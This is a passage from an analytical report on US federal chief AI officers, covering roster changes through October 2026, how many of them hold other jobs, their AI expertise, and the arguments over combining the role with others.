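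The White House also posted names on AI.gov. That list covered 69 agencies by October 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, but it later disappeared from the site. In 2025 FedScoop reconstructed part of it, naming 17 of about two dozen members of the CAIO Council, which does not include most small agencies.

In July 2026, the CAIO Council's website named only one person, Barbaccia. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, reported on July 31 that he was leaving, and OMB expected him to go at the end of August.

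Commercial personnel data looks unreliable too. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) used data from Leadership Connect, a directory of officials, to compare 17 members of the council under Biden with nine under Trump. It concluded that Trump's council leaned more toward security and day-to-day operations. But six of the nine "Trump-era" members were already CAIOs on OMB's 2024 list, and one of those six, Jonathan Mayer of the Justice Department, had left in early 2025, according to the trade press. Because the groups are small and the dates doubtful, the comparison is weak evidence that the two administrations chose different kinds of people.

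### The October 2026 list

The fullest recent roster is *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, which the trade publication GovCIO Media & Research updated on October 19, 2026. GovCIO relied on agency websites, official AI plans and LinkedIn profiles. The first entry, for the White House, names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads a task force on AI but isn't an agency CAIO. The other entries cover 25 agencies, 21 of them CFO Act agencies.

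The table compares OMB's list with GovCIO's entries for the 24 large agencies. The last column gives other jobs only where GovCIO's October page mentions them.

| Agency | OMB's list, 2024 | GovCIO's list, October 2026 | Other current job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Christopher Alvares | Christopher Alvares | Chief data officer |
| Commerce | Brian Epley | Brian Epley | CIO |
| Defense (now War) | Radha Plumb | Cameron Stanley | None given |
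| Education | Gary Stevens | Vijay Sharma | Chief technology officer |
| Energy | Helena Fu | Unknown | |
| Health and Human Services | Micky Tripathi (acting) | David Hong (acting) | Acting CIO |
| Homeland Security | Eric Hysen | Unknown | |
| Housing and Urban Development | Vinay Singh | Unknown | |
| Interior | Joan Mooney | Jay McMaster | Unclear |
| Justice | Jonathan Mayer | Unknown | |
| Labor | Mangala Kuppa | Mangala Kuppa | CIO |
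| State | Matthew Graviss | Amy Ritualo (acting) | Chief data officer |
| Transportation | Vinn White (acting) | Brian Brotsos (acting) | Acting chief data officer |
| Treasury | Todd Conklin | Paras Malik | None given |
| Veterans Affairs | Charles Worthington | Kimberly McManus (acting) | None given |
| EPA | Vaughn Noga | Niki Maslin | Chief technology officer |
| GSA | Zach Whitman | Zach Whitman | None given |
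| NASA | Dave Salvagnini | Kevin Murphy (acting) | Acting chief data officer |
| National Science Foundation | Dorothy Aronson | Michael Hauck (acting) | None given |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Scott Flanders | Not covered | |
| Office of Personnel Management | Guy Cavallo (acting) | Perryn Ashmore (acting) | Unclear |
| Small Business Administration | Stephen Kucharski | Not covered | |
| Social Security Administration | Brian Peltier | Unknown | |
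| Agency for International Development | Jason Gray (acting) | Not covered | |

GovCIO also names Jared Seehafer at the Food and Drug Administration and Marco Peraza at the Federal Trade Commission. It marks the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as unknown and lists "N/A" for the National Archives, where the CIO and the chief innovation officer share the AI work.

Eleven officials are named without an "acting" label and seven are acting. The holders of six other posts are unknown, and one post is marked "N/A". Of the 15 cabinet departments, four have acting officials and four have officials who are unknown. No later appointment appears to have filled any of the six unknown posts by early December 2026.

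This tally relies on one web page, and some of the names on it are uncertain. Interior's AI plan lists McMaster as CAIO, but his LinkedIn title changed to AI systems architect in February 2026. Ashmore's LinkedIn page also lists a different job from the Office of Personnel Management's 2025 plan. Hauck is only "reportedly" the acting CAIO of the National Science Foundation, whose website doesn't list him.

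A post marked "unknown" may still be filled. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) lists the CAIO among those who prepared it, so someone seems to have held the post that September. Fu, Energy's CAIO in 2024, now calls herself deputy CAIO on LinkedIn, which suggests that someone else is CAIO.

The gaps at Homeland Security and Housing look like a side effect of giving one person both jobs. At both departments the previous CIO was also the CAIO. Each has since replaced its CIO, but GovCIO couldn't tell whether the new one had also become CAIO. An agency can't easily go without a CIO, but if the CAIO title is only an addition to another job, outsiders may not notice for months that nobody holds it.

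### Who stayed and who left

Only four of the 21 large agencies on both lists have the same CAIO on each: Agriculture, Commerce, Labor and GSA. Alvares and Whitman have held their posts since 2023, before M-24-10 was issued. Whitman had joined GSA as its chief data scientist only a few months before becoming CAIO.

A change of president explains some, but not all, of the turnover elsewhere. At Homeland Security, Hysen was CAIO from September 2023. David Larrimore later held the title while serving as chief technology officer, and left on April 25, 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* (2025). The next CAIO was Antoine McCord, the department's CIO. GovCIO dates his appointment as CAIO to March 2025, before Larrimore left.

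McCord held four jobs at once. Besides being CIO and CAIO, he was the department's acting chief information security officer and head of its biometric identity office, according to IT Brew's *Federal shifts and health tech*. He left in August 2026, and Kyle Schutt took over as interim CIO and head of the biometric office on August 31.

The Department of Health and Human Services had an acting CAIO in each list that included the post. Tripathi held it in 2024. Clark Minor, the CIO, was acting CAIO in July 2026. By October, Hong had replaced him in both roles, also on an acting basis. The National Science Foundation has had at least two acting CAIOs since Aronson, and the first served nine months.

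Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) studied 27 former CAIOs and found that they mostly continued the careers they already had. That is unsurprising if the role was usually added to another job.

### Stanford's count of dual-hatted CAIOs

Wang and colleagues made the most careful count of CAIOs with a second job. They started from an official directory of 286 agencies and subagencies and cut the list to 266. For each, they checked its AI web page and AI.gov, searched Google and the AI search engine Perplexity, and read the compliance plans that agencies had to publish by September 2024. They then looked up each CAIO's other titles, education and career, mostly on agency websites and LinkedIn. They also interviewed some CAIOs anonymously.

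The researchers found chief AI officers (CAIOs) at 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30%, by October 20, 2024. This understates compliance, because many of the 266 are parts of larger departments. All 24 CFO Act agencies had disclosed a CAIO, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Among agencies that aren't part of a larger one, the share was 76%. Other agencies may have given OMB a name without publishing it. It is unclear how the researchers treated independent regulators, since their appendix describes these as both inside and outside the scope of M-24-10.

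Of the 80 in Stanford's figures, 71 (89%) also held another executive or administrative role, most often CIO (29%), followed by chief data officer (15%). Nextgov/FCW's *The Rise of the Chief AI Officer* (2024), which introduced a series of interviews that October, described both standalone appointments and ones combined with another job.

The 89% is a count of titles and doesn't show how much time these officials spent on AI. A CAIO with a second job can still do substantial work on AI. Hysen, who was CIO and CAIO at Homeland Security, told Axios in May 2024 that AI took up more than half of his time. He may be unusual, since Biden's executive order had given his department many AI tasks.

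Only 20 agencies asked Congress for staff to support the CAIO in their fiscal year 2025 budgets. Outside the Defense Department, those agencies wanted between one and nine people each, and agencies that requested money for the CAIO's office sought $270,000 on average. That wouldn't pay for much of an office, which may partly explain why agencies would pick executives who already had an office.

The short deadline probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that agencies had known about the requirement for about a year by the time of the count. That is a fair point about agencies that had made no public appointment, but it is less convincing about dual-hatting, since an agency that had already picked an existing official had no reason to keep looking.

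### What the CAIOs knew about AI

There is little evidence that CAIOs had the AI expertise OMB wanted. Of the 80 CAIOs in the Stanford study, 32 had a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 34 had one in another field. Wang and colleagues couldn't find the degrees of the other 14. Nineteen had doctorates, three of them in computer science. Forty-five had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of them had done so in jobs focused on AI.

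Nearly all the chief AI officers (CAIOs) had come from inside government. The exception was Mayer, whom the Justice Department recruited from a university post in computer science and public affairs. One CAIO told the researchers that the CAIO Council had too little knowledge of AI.

Petrosyan and Akinwumi had reached a similar view in July 2024. They work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group concerned with discrimination in housing and lending. They identified 16 CAIOs and looked closely at eight whose agencies affect housing, including those at Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and Treasury. They compared the officials' public profiles with a model job description built from M-24-10, a survey, seven interviews and 14 job advertisements for similar posts in industry.

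The eight had strong records in leadership, public service and modernizing technology. But Petrosyan and Akinwumi found little evidence that most of them had expertise in applied AI or experience in protecting civil rights when agencies use AI. Housing's CAIO had been its chief financial officer, and they gave no estimate of his experience in AI or technology. They estimated that the other seven had between four and 17 years of experience, but that range covers technology in general as well as AI. In the industry advertisements, employers asked for an average of nine years in AI or a related field.

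These findings are suggestive at best. Public profiles can omit relevant work, and no agency provided its CAIO job description when asked. The survey had only 38 responses, 61% of them from people affiliated with consumer rights groups, so the model job description reflects what those groups want as well as what the role needs. Still, the Stanford study used a larger sample and a different method, and its findings were much the same. CAIOs had plenty of experience running government technology, and their main weakness was knowledge of AI.

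Petrosyan and Akinwumi recommended that agencies disclose more about their chief AI officers, use common criteria to choose them, train them and measure their performance. Publishing a job description would be an easy first step.

### Dual-hatting in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford count since. GovCIO's October 2026 page lists ten of its 18 named officials as holding another technology or data post. They are the nine in the table above and Peraza, who is also the Federal Trade Commission's acting CIO and chief data officer. An earlier GovCIO Media & Research article, *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, adds two more officials with second jobs. Malik was also counselor to the Treasury secretary, and McManus was also deputy chief technology officer at Veterans Affairs.

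Twelve of 18 is two-thirds, well below 89%, but this doesn't show that second jobs have become less common. The sample is small, and GovCIO didn't set out to record every second job. The count also depends on how one classifies a single post such as Stanley's at the Pentagon, which combines AI with other digital work.

In the same article, updated on July 21, 2026, GovCIO counted at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments with some overlap among their chief technology roles, up from ten in an earlier version. The count covers CIOs, chief technology officers, chief data officers and chief information security officers as well as CAIOs. The Justice Department was included because its chief information security officer also ran a cybersecurity office. Of the ten cabinet departments in GovCIO's table of examples, eight had a CAIO with a second job.

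GovCIO also cites a survey of chief data officers by the Data Foundation, a nonprofit, and the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* reports that 30% of respondents were also CAIOs in 2025. The survey went to 189 people and had a 12% response rate, so this was about seven of 23 respondents, too few to show how common it is to hold both posts.

### What practitioners think of combined roles

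At the Office of Personnel Management, Taka Ariga was simultaneously CAIO, chief data officer and director of enterprise data and AI. Ariga told GovCIO Media & Research that combining roles can speed up decisions, make it clearer who is accountable and keep data and AI work aligned. Small and mid-sized agencies may also lack the budget or legal authority for another senior executive.

Nick Hart, the Data Foundation's president, gave a more specific reason for combining the data and AI roles. He argued that whether an AI system works depends heavily on the quality of its data, so it helps if the person who approves the system also understands the data. This is a good argument for giving the AI role to a chief data officer, but it doesn't apply to a CIO whose background is in networks.

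Some of the CAIOs Wang and colleagues interviewed also defended the practice. An existing official already knows the agency's systems and people, which helped with tight deadlines. One said organizations may resist adding another chief and question whether they need one. Others thought a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time job.

The main argument against holding several posts is lack of time. "While responsibilities multiplied, time did not," Ariga said, and constantly handling urgent problems can leave too little time for strategy. Ariga also warned that without clear authority and capable teams, combined roles can become titles that exist mostly for show. CAIOs at larger agencies told the Stanford researchers that a dedicated post had benefits, because they have to answer questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press in addition to doing the AI work.

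In the Data Foundation's survey, the share of chief data officers who worked with the private sector at least monthly fell from 72% to 57% in a year, and the share who engaged the public that often fell from 40% to 28%. Hart took this as a warning that agencies were combining roles faster than they were providing resources. But the survey also found that 57% of the officers had five or fewer full-time staff, up from 36%, after a year of government-wide job cuts. Smaller teams could explain the decline just as well, and the published results don't compare officers who hold two roles with the rest.

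The arguments for combining roles mostly concern small agencies and the arguments against mostly concern large ones, so they conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues similarly advised agencies to weigh the tradeoffs for themselves and perhaps move toward dedicated CAIOs as their AI work grows. They also wanted the role to be more visible to the public, and warned that a narrow focus on deadlines and rules could produce "compliance theater". The Partnership advised OMB against dual-hatting without distinguishing between large and small agencies.

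### Whether dual-hatted agencies do worse

None of these sources measures whether agencies manage AI better or worse when their CAIO has a second job. Wang and colleagues checked whether agencies had met formal requirements and wrote that they were "unable to assess their effectiveness". Petrosyan and Akinwumi judged the officials' résumés, and GovCIO counted job titles.

With a list of CAIOs' other jobs and the AI inventories, researchers could compare how often agencies with and without a full-time CAIO had the required safeguards in place. But only nine of the 80 CAIOs in the Stanford data had no second job, which is a very small group to compare with the other 71. Agencies that can afford a full-time CAIO may also have more staff and money for AI, so a better record wouldn't necessarily be due to the CAIO. After so much turnover, it would also often be unclear whose work the results reflected.
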